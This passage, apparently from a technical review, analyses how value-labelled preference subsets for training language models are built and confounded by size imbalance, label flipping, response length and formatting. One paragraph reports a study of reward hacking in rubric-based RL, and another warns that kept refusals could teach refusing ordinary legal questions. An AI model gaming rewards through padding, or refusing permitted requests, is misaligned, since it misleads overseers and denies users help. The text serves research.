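Human judgement is the standard in all these checks, but people often disagree about which values a text expresses. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 people rated how strongly posts on the social network X expressed 19 Schwartz values, after training on example posts and passing a short test. The average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only 0.20, and between a person's and GPT-4o's it was 0.17. The researchers call this measure very conservative, because most ratings are zero and small differences can change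 the ranking a lot. Caring, probably the closest of the 19 values to empathy, was among the values people disagreed about most. For eight values, how strongly people held the value themselves predicted whether they saw it in a post.

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) ran a similar test on AI responses. They collected 3,060 human ratings of advice, some of it from a model prompted to prioritise particular values. On a six-point scale, people rated those values only 0.19 points higher in this advice than in advice written without the instruction. They report that their labelling model's ratings tracked the human ones, but the small difference suggests readers may barely notice a value that a developer has deliberately added.

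A stricter test is whether people who hold a value recognise their own thinking in texts labelled with it. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared people's survey scores with how similar they found various texts to their own thoughts. Only 5% of the sampled texts from one existing dataset and 10% from another matched their original labels on this test. This mismatch is less of a problem for selecting training data, where the aim is a trait that readers can see, but a subset labelled "benevolence" may still not contain what benevolent people would say.

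Labelling models can also improve with a modest amount of human data. Epstein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on averaged ratings of 600 posts on which people largely agreed. Its correlation with individual raters rose from 0.17 to 0.29, which is about how well the average rating of eight or more people correlates with individual raters. Arora and colleagues prompted Mistral without fine-tuning it.

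## Why do some values have far more pairs than others?

The fifteen subsets that Arora and colleagues built differ in size by a factor of about 100.

| Value | Pairs | Share of all entries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 66,509 | 31.4 |
| Honesty | 31,483 | 14.8 |
| Creativity | 30,779 | 14.5 |
| Curiosity | 15,758 | 7.4 |
| Fairness | 12,418 | 5.9 |
| Personalization | 11,598 | 5.5 |
| Engagement | 8,899 | 4.2 |
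| Legality | 8,543 | 4.0 |
| Privacy | 6,425 | 3.0 |
| Open-mindedness | 5,826 | 2.7 |
| Humor | 5,211 | 2.5 |
| Justice | 3,590 | 1.7 |
| Discretion | 2,628 | 1.2 |
| Deception | 1,780 | 0.8 |
| Violence | 637 | 0.3 |

The imbalance in the underlying data is probably even greater, because the researchers only considered values with at least 500 samples, and violence barely met that minimum.

Obi and colleagues also found that values were unevenly distributed in the 6,501 HH-RLHF texts they labelled by hand. Information seeking was the main value in 36.96% of them and wisdom or knowledge in 30.75%. Duty and accountability followed with 9.52%, civility and tolerance with 7.61%, empathy and helpfulness with 6.09%, well-being and peace with 5.94%, and justice and rights with 3.12%.

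Empathy ranks first in one count and fifth of seven in the other, largely because the two teams counted differently. Obi and colleagues gave each text a single label, whereas Mistral could list several values per response. Arora and colleagues also left out the Practical and Epistemic categories, which would probably have contained the most common values.

The distribution also depends on the dataset. Obi and colleagues ran their classifier on HH-RLHF, Alpaca GPT-4-LLM (instructions with answers by GPT-4), and OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons (answers to questions).

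| Dataset | Wisdom or knowledge (%) | Information seeking (%) | Justice and rights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, chosen responses | 33.84 | 31.71 | 1.76 |
| Alpaca GPT-4-LLM | 66.56 | 26.45 | 0.17 |
| WebGPT Comparisons | 78.17 | 5.67 | 0.04 |

The 0.04% for WebGPT is about eight texts out of 19,578. The classifier was trained only on HH-RLHF examples, so it may be less accurate on the other two datasets, but classifier errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

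### Prompts and the purpose of a dataset

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, divide the making of a preference dataset into three steps. Someone writes a prompt x, one or more models produce the responses y₁ and y₂, and an annotator adds a mark m:

P(x, y₁, y₂, m) = P(x) · P(y₁, y₂ | x) · P(m | x, y₁, y₂)

The size of a value-specific subset depends on the first two steps and on how the labelling model names values. The annotator's mark has no effect on it.

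Many values only come up in certain conversations, so the number of pairs for each value depends partly on the prompts. Huang and colleagues found that "healthy boundaries" was strongly associated with requests for relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" with questions about controversial events. A dataset with few questions about relationships will therefore have few pairs about healthy boundaries. In Huang and colleagues' data, five values, led by helpfulness and professionalism, made up nearly 24% of all occurrences, while three quarters of the 3,307 values each occurred less than 0.04% of the time.

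A dataset's purpose affects which prompts it contains. Some of the crowdworkers who wrote prompts for HH-RLHF were trying to provoke harmful answers. Obi and colleagues' examples for justice and rights include a user who asks how to buy a slave and another who sees nothing wrong with hitting a dog. Few people would write such prompts for a system built to answer factual queries, which probably explains much of the difference between HH-RLHF and WebGPT.

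### How the responses were generated

Even a prompt that raises a value adds no pairs to that value's subset if both responses treat the value alike. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets whose annotators were all told to start conversations about values. For PRISM, 21 language models generated responses independently at a high temperature, which makes word choice more random. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote several responses to each prompt and was asked to make them express diverse values.

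The pairs in PRISM differ mostly in style, tone and refusal. On abortion or religion, for instance, one response gives substantive information and the other is a refusal. In Community Alignment, the style is fairly consistent and the content varies more. For example, only one response may mention environmental concerns, or one may offer practical steps while the other suggests a change of mindset. Movva and colleagues think the sampling method is the likely reason for this difference, although the two datasets also differ in their annotators and languages.

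Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), who created Community Alignment, tested this more directly in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They kept the PRISM prompts and changed only the responses. One version used the original responses from 21 models, another used independent responses from a single Llama model, and a third used responses that the same Llama model wrote together when asked for four that "represent diverse values". GPT-4o then marked which response in each pair better fitted a target value, such as traditional values or survival values (an emphasis on economic and physical security).

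The researchers fine-tuned models on each version and had GPT-4o compare them with the original models. Models trained on independent responses won about as often as expected by chance, even when the responses came from 21 different models. Those trained on the jointly written responses won about 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o both marked the training data and judged the results, so the exact win rates depend on how it interprets each value, but this was the same for all three versions.

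Some values have far more pairs than others because current models tend to give similar answers to value-laden questions. On a set of everyday prompts, four independent responses included at least one with traditional values 15% of the time and at least one with survival values 30% of the time. Asking one model for responses with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%, although the instruction named neither value. Raising the temperature had no consistent effect.

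Two of the datasets that Arora and colleagues used, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, have the same problem. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured the stance of responses in both datasets on topics such as immigration and abortion. The chosen and rejected responses usually took nearly the same stance and differed more in wording, tone or length.

### The exactly-one rule

The formula for missed labels also applies to subset sizes. If each response to a prompt has probability q of getting the label for a value, independently of the other response, the share of pairs that the rule keeps is

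2q(1 − q)

This is 50% when q is 0.5, but only 18% when q is 0.9 and 2% when q is 0.99. The rule therefore drops most pairs for values that nearly all or almost no responses express. Values that models express about half the time should have the largest subsets.

The number of pairs also depends on how a value is spread across prompts. Suppose half of the prompts are about personal troubles, where 90% of responses are empathetic, and half are about spreadsheets, where 10% are. Overall, 50% of responses express empathy. But usually both responses to a prompt express empathy or neither does, so the rule keeps 18% of pairs, instead of the 50% it would keep if half of the responses to every prompt were empathetic.

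Empathy has the largest subset even though most models express it by default. Inconsistent labelling could explain this. If every response expressed some empathy and Mistral listed it for a random half of them, the rule would keep half of all pairs.

### How finely values are named

Mistral generated its own names for values, so synonyms and narrower names split the count for a value. For example, autonomy appears in Huang and colleagues' catalogue as "personal autonomy", "patient autonomy", "learner autonomy" and "team autonomy". A value that people usually describe with one common word will have a larger subset than an equally frequent value with many names.

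Broader categories would change the ranking. Obi and colleagues' category for justice and rights also covers fairness and privacy, which Arora and colleagues treat as separate values. Together, the three subsets have 22,433 entries, which would move justice from twelfth place to fourth. The merged subset would be somewhat smaller, because some pairs are in more than one of the three. A pair with "fairness" in one response and "justice" in the other would also drop out, since both responses would express the merged value.

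### What the imbalance does in training

Arora and colleagues trained on every subset for five epochs, meaning five passes through the data. With N pairs and B pairs per update, the number of updates is

5N / B

If the batch size B were 32, the empathy model would get about 10,400 updates and the violence model about 100. The learning rate was the same for all subsets, so the empathy model could move much further from its starting point. It was also trained on a much wider range of prompts. A difference between the two models could be due to the values or to the amount of training.

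Small subsets are also more prone to accidental confounds. Take a feature that has nothing to do with the target value, such as which response mentions a number. By chance alone, it could favour the rewarded response in up to about 54% of the violence pairs in which it differs at all, but only about 50.4% of the empathy pairs. (These are the upper ends of 95% ranges if the feature differs in every pair; they are wider if it differs in fewer.)

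Imbalance has another effect when one model is trained on conflicting preferences at once. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differ. They varied one group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. On reworded training questions, the models favoured the group with the larger share more strongly than that share would predict. This happened with all five sequences of training methods tested, though much less when models reasoned before answering. The result may not apply to a value such as humor, which has no opposing side and is mostly absent from the other responses.

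### Does size explain how often models express a value?

Subset size only partly predicts how often models express a value. Arora and colleagues report this frequency for models that were both trained on a value's subset and instructed to express the value. Across the fifteen values, the rank correlation between subset size and expression is 0.53, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. But models can express two values at very different rates even when the subsets are similar in size, as the first four rows of this table show.

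| Value | Pairs | Outputs with the value, β = 0.1 (%) | Outputs with the value, β = 0.9 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 12,418 | 46.90 | 39.42 |
| Personalization | 11,598 | 8.54 | 5.52 |
| Engagement | 8,899 | 2.23 | 2.08 |
| Legality | 8,543 | 20.39 | 18.87 |
| Curiosity | 15,758 | 14.09 | 8.13 |
| Justice | 3,590 | 50.39 | 49.89 |

Arora and colleagues use justice and curiosity to argue that models pick up some values more easily than others. They report "over 150k" samples for curiosity in their text but 15,758 in their table, and the larger figure is almost certainly a slip. With the table's figure, curiosity has about four times as many pairs as justice, rather than more than forty times. Justice still appears in far more outputs despite having fewer pairs, about 50% compared with 14% for curiosity.

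However, the test prompts favour justice. They come from *IssueBench* (2025), a collection of writing requests about 212 political issues. An essay on fascism almost inevitably involves questions of justice, whereas curiosity and engagement often appear as follow-up questions to a user, which rarely suit an essay. Justice was among the five most common values even when Arora and colleagues trained assistant models on deception or violence. A test with personal or practical questions might well produce a different ranking.

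The results for different settings of β suggest that the justice pairs contributed little. A higher β keeps the model closer to where it started, so a value learned from the pairs should become less common as β rises. Curiosity falls from 14% to 8% between the two settings in the table, while justice barely changes. Much of the 50% for justice probably comes from the political topics and the instruction to express justice.

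A model's starting tendencies also affect how far training shifts its stance. Bhatia and colleagues generated pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it, then trained models to prefer one side or the other. Both versions used the same pairs, so the number of pairs can't explain any difference between them. With DPO, training Qwen3-4B to support immigration raised its probability of support by 0.56, while training it to oppose immigration raised its probability of opposition by only 0.16. On the death penalty, a Llama model moved further towards opposition (0.81) than towards support (0.30). They conclude that DPO strengthens stances a model already leans towards and only partly shifts it towards others.

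How much the responses in a pair differ can also matter more than the number of pairs. DPO on UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 pairs raised support for abortion by 0.07, while DPO on the 9,453 generated pairs raised it by 0.84 in a Llama model, partly because the generated pairs were all about contested topics, unlike most of UltraFeedback.

In a parallel case, Obi and colleagues' classifier scored highest on justice and rights (0.88 on a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.63 for empathy), with only about half as many labelled examples as empathy had. They attribute its poor scores on empathy and well-being to a lack of examples, but that can't explain this gap. Perhaps justice has more distinctive vocabulary, which would make it easier both to recognise and to learn.

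### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to draw equal-sized samples. Cutting every subset to 637 pairs would equalize the amount of training but discard 95% of the data. The samples would still differ in quality. At the precision that human annotators found, about 631 of the violence pairs would reward a response that expresses the value, compared with about 242 of the empathy pairs. A higher limit would keep more data but exclude some values. Justice, discretion, deception and violence would drop out at a limit of 4,000 pairs, the size that Liu, Bhatia and colleagues chose for each of their 49 subsets.

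Reweighting keeps all the data and gives rare values more influence. *PVminerLLM2* (2026), which uses preference optimization to train models to extract information from what patients write, sets the weight of example i by its rarest label:

ωᵢ = max (1 / n_κ), over all labels κ in example i

where n_κ is the number of training examples with label κ. With the counts above, a pair labelled with violence would weigh 104 times as much as a pair labelled only with empathy. In practice *PVminerLLM2* uses a smoother version, in which weights are proportional to (1 − b) / (1 − bⁿ) for a constant b just below 1. With b = 0.9999, the ratio falls from 104 to about 16.

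Large weights make training depend heavily on a few pairs, including any with wrong labels. Reweighting helps only when one model trains on several values together. If every pair in a subset has the same weight, dividing by the total weight, as *PVminerLLM2* does, cancels the effect.

A developer who trains a separate model on each subset can repeat the smaller subsets until every model has had the same number of updates. To match five passes through the empathy subset, a model would need about 522 passes through the violence subset, and would probably memorise many of the responses. Repetition also adds no new prompts, so the model would learn any accidental confound in the 637 violence pairs more thoroughly.

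Generating new pairs adds real variety, and no other remedy here can create contrasts missing from the original data. Bhatia and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer each one twice, once as a strong supporter of a position and once as a strong opponent. They checked 100 pairs by hand and found that the responses followed the instructions. The same method could produce pairs for humor or discretion.

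But the new responses may also express the generating model's own values, and Arora and colleagues give this risk as a reason for using existing data. The instruction can also introduce other differences between the paired responses. In Bhatia and colleagues' example about fighting climate change, the supportive response lists strategies, while the opposing one argues about economic costs. A model trained on such pairs could learn to give practical advice as well as to support climate action.

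Even equal numbers of pairs may not lead to equal expression. Liu, Xu and colleagues took models that already favoured one group's opinions and trained them further on a balanced set. With DPO, the models stayed close to their initial preference, and those with an extreme preference needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on example answers, brought every model to neutral when opposing answers made up between 40% and 60% of the mixture.

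## How does choosing pairs by value also choose for length, style or quality?

Arora and colleagues' selection rule does not control for length, formatting or accuracy, so the rewarded response may also be longer, better formatted or more accurate. Such a difference comes partly from the annotators' preferences and partly from the texts themselves. Flipping removes the annotators' part, whether they preferred longer responses or correct ones.

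### The length gap with and without flipping

In a pair that meets the exactly-one rule, call the response that expresses the target value a and the other one b. Training rewards a, so the length gap is

L(a) − L(b)

where L is length in words. Let G₁ be the average gap in pairs where the annotators chose a, and G₀ the average gap in pairs where they chose b. If a researcher keeps only unflipped pairs, the annotators chose a in all of them, so the subset's average gap is G₁. With flipping, the subset also includes the pairs in which they chose b. If the annotators chose a in a share k of the pairs, the average gap is then

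k · G₁ + (1 − k) · G₀

Suppose the annotators chose response a over response b in half of the pairs. In those pairs, a was 60 words longer than b on average, and in the other half it was 20 words shorter. If we keep only the pairs where they chose a, the preferred response is 60 words longer on average. If we also keep the other pairs and flip their labels so that a is preferred, the average gap is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (−20) = +20 words.

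The 40-word difference between the two results arises because annotators tended to choose the longer response. In general, the difference is (1 − k)(G₁ − G₀), which is zero if the gap is the same whichever response they chose. Flipping removes this part because it keeps every pair, whichever response the annotators chose. The remaining 20 words come from the link between the value and length in the texts themselves, which flipping does not remove.

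A share of one half is realistic, since the annotators chose the honest response in 45% of pairs in the subsets of Arora and colleagues. With that share and the same two gaps, flipping would give +16 words.

The calculation works for any feature one can count or score. For style, L can be the number of bullet points or exclamation marks, or it can be 1 for a response that uses headings and 0 for one that doesn't.

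*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction in describing length as a confounding factor in reward models. Length may correlate with what people want from a response because both have a common cause, or because annotators tend to prefer longer text.

How strongly they lean that way depends on the dataset. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) analysed MultiPref, which has votes from 227 annotators, in *BA-DPO*. The longer response won about 73% of the time when it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between a response's length and its helpfulness rating. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but unflipped pairs from MultiPref would probably have a much larger length gap than those from HelpSteer2.

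Annotators may also prefer longer answers because those answers are better. Ferrara and colleagues model an annotator's impression of a response as

r(x, y) + θ · d(y)

where r is the response's real quality, d is 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one, and θ is the annotator's bias towards length. Adding some amount to r for every long response and subtracting the same amount from every annotator's θ leaves all predicted votes unchanged. The 73% could therefore reflect better answers, bias, or any mixture of the two, and Ferrara and colleagues conclude that deciding how much of it to treat as bias is a normative choice. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government platform for comparing chatbots, similarly warns that the influence of answer style is hard to separate from genuine preference.

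Outside evidence about quality can help show whether people prefer longer answers because they are better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that people preferred longer answers to clinical questions even when they were no better on safety-critical criteria. Without such evidence, a reasonable preference for fuller answers may explain some of the 40 words in the example.

### How the annotators' choice links independent traits

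Annotators' choices can produce a length gap between chosen and rejected responses even if honesty and length are unrelated. This would happen if, for example, honest long, honest short, dishonest long and dishonest short responses were equally common, and annotators chose any response that was honest or long.

| Type of response | Share of all responses | Chosen? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and long | 25% | yes |
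| Honest and short | 25% | yes |
| Not honest and long | 25% | yes |
| Not honest and short | 25% | no |

Suppose half of all responses are long, whether or not they are honest, and a response is chosen if it is either honest or long. Half of the chosen honest responses are then long, but all of the other chosen responses are. Among chosen responses, honest ones are therefore shorter on average, even though honesty and length were independent before selection.

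Statisticians call the choice a collider because it is a common effect of two causes, and the resulting false association collider bias. This bias could mislead a researcher who checks for a length confound by looking only at chosen responses. Here, the researcher would conclude that an honesty subset favours short answers.

The same selection has the opposite effect within pairs. Suppose each pair has one honest response and one that isn't, and each response is either long or short, with long responses 100 words longer than short ones. The four combinations of lengths are equally common. Annotators give a response one point for being honest and one for being long, then choose the response with more points, tossing a coin if there is a tie.

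| Honest response | Other response | Length gap | How often annotators choose the honest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Long | 0 | always |
| Long | Short | +100 | always |
| Short | Short | 0 | always |
| Short | Long | −100 | half of the time |

The average gap over all these pairs is zero. Keeping only the pairs in which the annotators chose the honest response discards half of those with a gap of −100 words and raises the average to about +14 words. Flipping the other pairs instead of discarding them brings the average back to zero.

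But flipping can't correct a similar bias in the value labels. If the labelling model wrongly lists honesty for many long responses, training rewards those responses with or without flipping.

A study of a different selection problem shows that the direction of such a bias can be hard to guess. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) examined methods that choose worked solutions for training by the average log-probability a model assigns to their tokens, as a measure of naturalness. The selected solutions were shorter, averaging about 9,800 tokens compared with about 15,400 for the others, even though longer solutions had higher average log-probabilities. This happened because the length of the individual reasoning steps had a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

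### What flipping costs

Flipping also removes the annotators' preference for correct answers. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness ratings, so the response that annotators rated less helpful was usually also less correct. A flipped pair from this dataset will therefore often reward the less correct answer.

The formula for the length gap also gives the size of this effect. Suppose the response annotators chose is on average one point more correct than the one they rejected, on HelpSteer2's scale from 0 to 4, whichever of the two expresses the value. Without flipping, the rewarded response is one point more correct on average. With flipping, the average difference is zero if annotators chose the value-expressing response in half of the pairs. If they chose it in 45% of pairs, the share for honesty in Arora and colleagues' counts, the difference is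 about −0.1, so the rewarded response would be slightly less correct on average.

Many pairs can be bad even when the average is near zero. For example, a user asks how many days a leap year has. One response says that it is an AI model and may be mistaken, but believes the answer is 365. The other just says 366. A labelling model that looks for admissions of limits may list honesty only for the first. Annotators will choose the second, so the pair enters the honesty subset with their preference flipped, and training rewards the wrong answer.

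Flipped pairs can also reduce relevance, as in the driving-test example, where the flipped pair rewarded sympathy and a vague tip over a useful list. They can reduce safety too, because the rejected response in a safety dataset is often the more harmful one. A flipped pair in the creativity subset could therefore reward an inventive answer to a dangerous request.

Arora and colleagues' models kept nearly the same scores on question-answering benchmarks, so any loss of accuracy was too small for those tests to show. But the tests don't measure whether answers are relevant, or whether they are accurate in ordinary conversation.

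The value may also be linked to quality, and flipping would leave that link in place, just as it leaves the 20 words. Some evidence from healthcare suggests a strong link for empathy. *Professional Quality and Empathy of Responses Provided by AI and Dentists* reports a correlation of 0.81 between how empathetic and how good people found answers to dental questions. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025), 1,454 people each rated one answer to a patient's question. They rated ChatGPT's answers higher than physicians' on empathy, quality, trust and how much they liked them.

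These ratings may overstate the link. Someone who likes an answer may rate it highly on everything, and both studies compare a chatbot with human professionals, who differ in many ways at once. The link doesn't appear in the preference data, where annotators chose the response with the empathy label slightly less than half of the time. (Errors in the empathy labels could hide it, however.)

### Why longer responses may express more values

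A longer response has more places in which a value can show. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but a simple model shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose each sentence has a probability t of expressing empathy, independently of the others, and one such sentence is enough for the label. A response with n sentences then gets the label with probability

1 − (1 − t)ⁿ

If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of triggering the label, a response of five sentences has a 23% chance of getting it, and a response of fifteen has a 54% chance. When a pair contains one response of each length and the exactly-one rule keeps it, the longer response has the label 80% of the time, so the rewarded response is about six sentences longer on average. This difference doesn't depend on the annotators, so flipping doesn't change it.

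Selecting for a value that consists in leaving something out favors shorter responses instead. A response is discreet only if no sentence reveals what should stay private. If each sentence has a 5% chance of doing so, 77% of five-sentence responses are discreet, but only 46% of fifteen-sentence ones. If each pair has one response of each length, the rewarded response would be the shorter one in 80% of the pairs that the rule keeps.

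The closest measurement concerns medical criteria rather than values. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, each with its own list of criteria. Most criteria require a response to include something, such as three symptoms of a disease, while others require it to avoid something, such as false statements. They compared responses to the same 500 questions at eight points during training. The correlation with length was 0.53 for meeting the first type of criterion and about zero for the second. It was 0.42 for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which resemble the caveats that may earn a response an honesty label.

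This pattern fits the argument but doesn't prove it. Responses nearly tripled in length during training, and about 90% of the reward was for including things. Training could therefore have increased both length and the number of criteria met without one causing the other. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their results as correlational.

Some direct evidence also links empathy to length. In *Empathy AI in healthcare*, a small study, length predicted how compassionate people considered a response. But the raters may simply have liked thorough answers, and the study didn't compare pairs from a preference dataset.

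The simple model also assumes that each sentence is equally likely to express the value, however long the response is. But *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the value preferences that five language models showed in short reactions and those they showed in long responses. A longer answer may therefore express different values, not just more of the same ones, so the direction and size of the length gap have to be measured separately for each value.

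### Features that are part of a value

When a response expresses a value, some of its features are part of that value and others only accompany it. Suppose someone describes a mushroom and asks whether it is safe to eat. An honest response says, "I can't tell from a description," and then gives a formal, bulleted list of poisonous species that look similar. The admission is a constitutive feature, because without it the response would no longer be honest about its limits. The bullets and formal tone are accompanying features, because a writer could turn the list into a paragraph and relax the tone without making the response less honest.

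One way to tell a confound from a constitutive feature is to rewrite the response without the feature and check whether readers still think it expresses the value. The distinction matters because removing a constitutive feature also removes the value. Suppose a researcher treats hedging as a confound and keeps only pairs in which both responses hedge equally. If hedging is what makes one response more honest than the other, the remaining pairs no longer differ in honesty, and the exactly-one rule would drop them all.

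Some of a response's extra length can be part of how it expresses the value. The admission about the mushroom, for example, has 13 words. If honest responses are 20 words longer on average and 13 of those words are the admission, only the other 7 are incidental to honesty. Cutting 20 words from the honest responses to close the gap would remove the admission too, whereas adding 20 words to the other responses would leave the honest ones unchanged.

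Ruben and colleagues' study shows how one might separate the two kinds of feature for empathy. Eleven coders rated 13 features in answers to 65 patient questions without knowing who had written each answer. ChatGPT's answers had more reassurance and more validation of the patient's feelings than the physicians' answers. They also had more biomedical information and a clearer structure. Comparing only the two sets of answers would therefore suggest that all these features are associated with empathy.

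Ruben and colleagues then grouped the features and tested which groups predicted the empathy ratings. A group that included validation, reassurance, praise for seeking help and non-judgmental language predicted the ratings of both ChatGPT's and the physicians' answers. A group of biomedical information and medical jargon wasn't a significant predictor for either, which suggests that these features only accompanied empathy. The role of structure is less clear. It predicted empathy in the physicians' answers, where it was grouped with encouragement to follow up, but not in ChatGPT's, where it was grouped with directive language.

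Such a test can't show by itself which features are part of the value, because a feature that only accompanies the value can also predict ratings if it usually occurs with one that is part of it. The researchers also took their list of features from existing definitions of empathy, and a different definition might have led to a different list. As with the annotators' votes on length, someone has to decide what counts as part of the value.

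Whether a refusal expresses legality can depend on the prompt. If a user asks for help forging a signature, refusing may be the main way a response expresses legality. If a tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give, a refusal to discuss the law doesn't express legality, and a helpful response explains the rule. Removing all refusals from the legality subset would lose good examples of the value, but keeping them all could teach a model to refuse ordinary legal questions.

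## Which features separate preferred from rejected responses in real datasets?

A feature can become a confound only if the responses in a pair differ in it. If they do, annotators may also have favoured one side, and a subset of unflipped pairs then inherits that preference. Movva and colleagues measured how often paired responses differ in a feature, and which response annotators chose when they did, in seven datasets. Two of these, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, are among the four that Arora and colleagues pooled. The others include PRISM, Community Alignment, Reddit comments ranked by users' upvotes, and LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors vote between two models' answers.

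### Finding features without choosing them in advance

Most earlier work tested features that researchers already suspected mattered, such as length or politeness. Movva and colleagues wanted a method that could also find unexpected ones. They subtract one response's embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers, from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild this difference from 32 features, using about four for each pair. A feature's score z is positive if response y₁ shows the feature more, negative if y₂ does, and zero if the autoencoder doesn't use the feature for that pair.

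The features have no names at this stage, so GPT-5 reads five pairs that score high on each feature and describes how the two responses differ, for example that one uses emojis. A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if these judgements correlate with the feature's scores. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass this check.

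A logistic regression then relates each feature to the annotators' choices:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ(c + w·z + g·d)

Here d is the number of words in y₁ minus the number in y₂, and the regression estimates c, w and g. If w is positive, then among pairs with the same difference in length, annotators tended to choose the response with the feature.

Movva and colleagues report each result as a change in win rate, Δ. With length held constant, Δ is the probability that y₁ wins when y₁ has the feature, minus the probability that y₁ wins when y₂ has it. Because the order of the two responses is random, the response with the feature wins a fraction (1 + Δ)/2 of the pairs. The last column of this table uses that conversion.

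| Dataset | Feature | Pairs in which it occurs (%) | Change in win rate (points) | Response with the feature wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | 45 | +19 | 59.5 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | 16 | −31 | 34.5 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | 16 | −48 | 26 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | 13 | −34 | 33 |
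| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | 23 | −14 | 43 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | 9 | −14 | 43 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | 27 | −34 | 33 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | 10 | +9 | 54.5 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | 10 | +7 | 53.5 |

Movva and colleagues compared how well the features and a reward model trained on the same data predict which response is preferred. They measured this by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. In HH-RLHF, the features reach 0.587 and the reward model 0.789, so the features achieve 30% (0.087/0.289) of the reward model's improvement over guessing. In LMArena they achieve 93%, and the average over five datasets is 67%.

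The low figure for HH-RLHF means the list of features omits most of what a reward model learns from that dataset. Some of what is missing may depend on the prompt, which the method doesn't use. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as coding problems, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. The lists therefore contain little information about accuracy, which is closely tied to the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2.

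Movva and colleagues warn that these features correlate with annotators' choices but may not have caused them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that more pairs of the same kind wouldn't settle the question, because a feature irrelevant to a response's quality can look the same in preference data as a relevant one.

### Length

Movva and colleagues hold response length constant because its effect on preferences was already well known. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested the rule that the longer response is always preferred. The rule was right for 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in a set of technical questions from Stack Exchange, and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of synthetic conversations that start from HH-RLHF prompts.

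Those figures are only a little above 50%, but the reward models trained on these datasets relied heavily on length. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD. When Singhal and colleagues trained a language model against the WebGPT reward model, its average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens. Only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher scores among responses of similar length.

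To find out why, they tracked how far the reward model scored the preferred response above the other one in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the difference stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. The longer response had won in most of the pairs the model ranked correctly with high confidence, while the shorter one had usually won in those it confidently got wrong. The "easy" examples, where preference followed length, had a disproportionate influence on the reward model.

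Balancing the data gave mixed results. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until the preferred response was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. On WebGPT, this eliminated the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and larger models may learn other features more easily. But if a value is hard to learn, for example because many of its labels are wrong, even a small length gap in a value-specific subset could account for much of what the model learns.

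In the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* found a length gap of about eight tokens between chosen and rejected responses. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise reports that chosen responses are slightly longer on average, but that length alone can't separate them from rejected ones. In PKU-SafeRLHF, Movva and colleagues found a change of −28 points for brief replies without explanation or guidance, even with length held constant. Annotators may have disliked the lack of content, but a regression with a single length term can leave some of length's effect in other features.

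HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings are almost unrelated to length (correlation 0.08). The evidence on length for UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored, is only indirect. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared annotators on the same MultiPref pairs. It measured the strength of a preference for a trait as the agreement beyond chance between an annotator's choices and the trait, multiplied by the share of pairs in which one response shows the trait more. For verbosity, the strength was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert judgements, 0.37 in both sets from non-experts, and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. UltraFeedback could therefore favour long responses at least as much as data labelled by people, but its responses and scoring instructions differ from MultiPref's.

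Large differences in length are also common. Ferrara and colleagues report that in 58.7% of MultiPref judgements, one response has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Even a loose link between a value and length is enough to give a subset of such pairs a substantial length gap, whether or not the researcher flips any of them.

### Formatting

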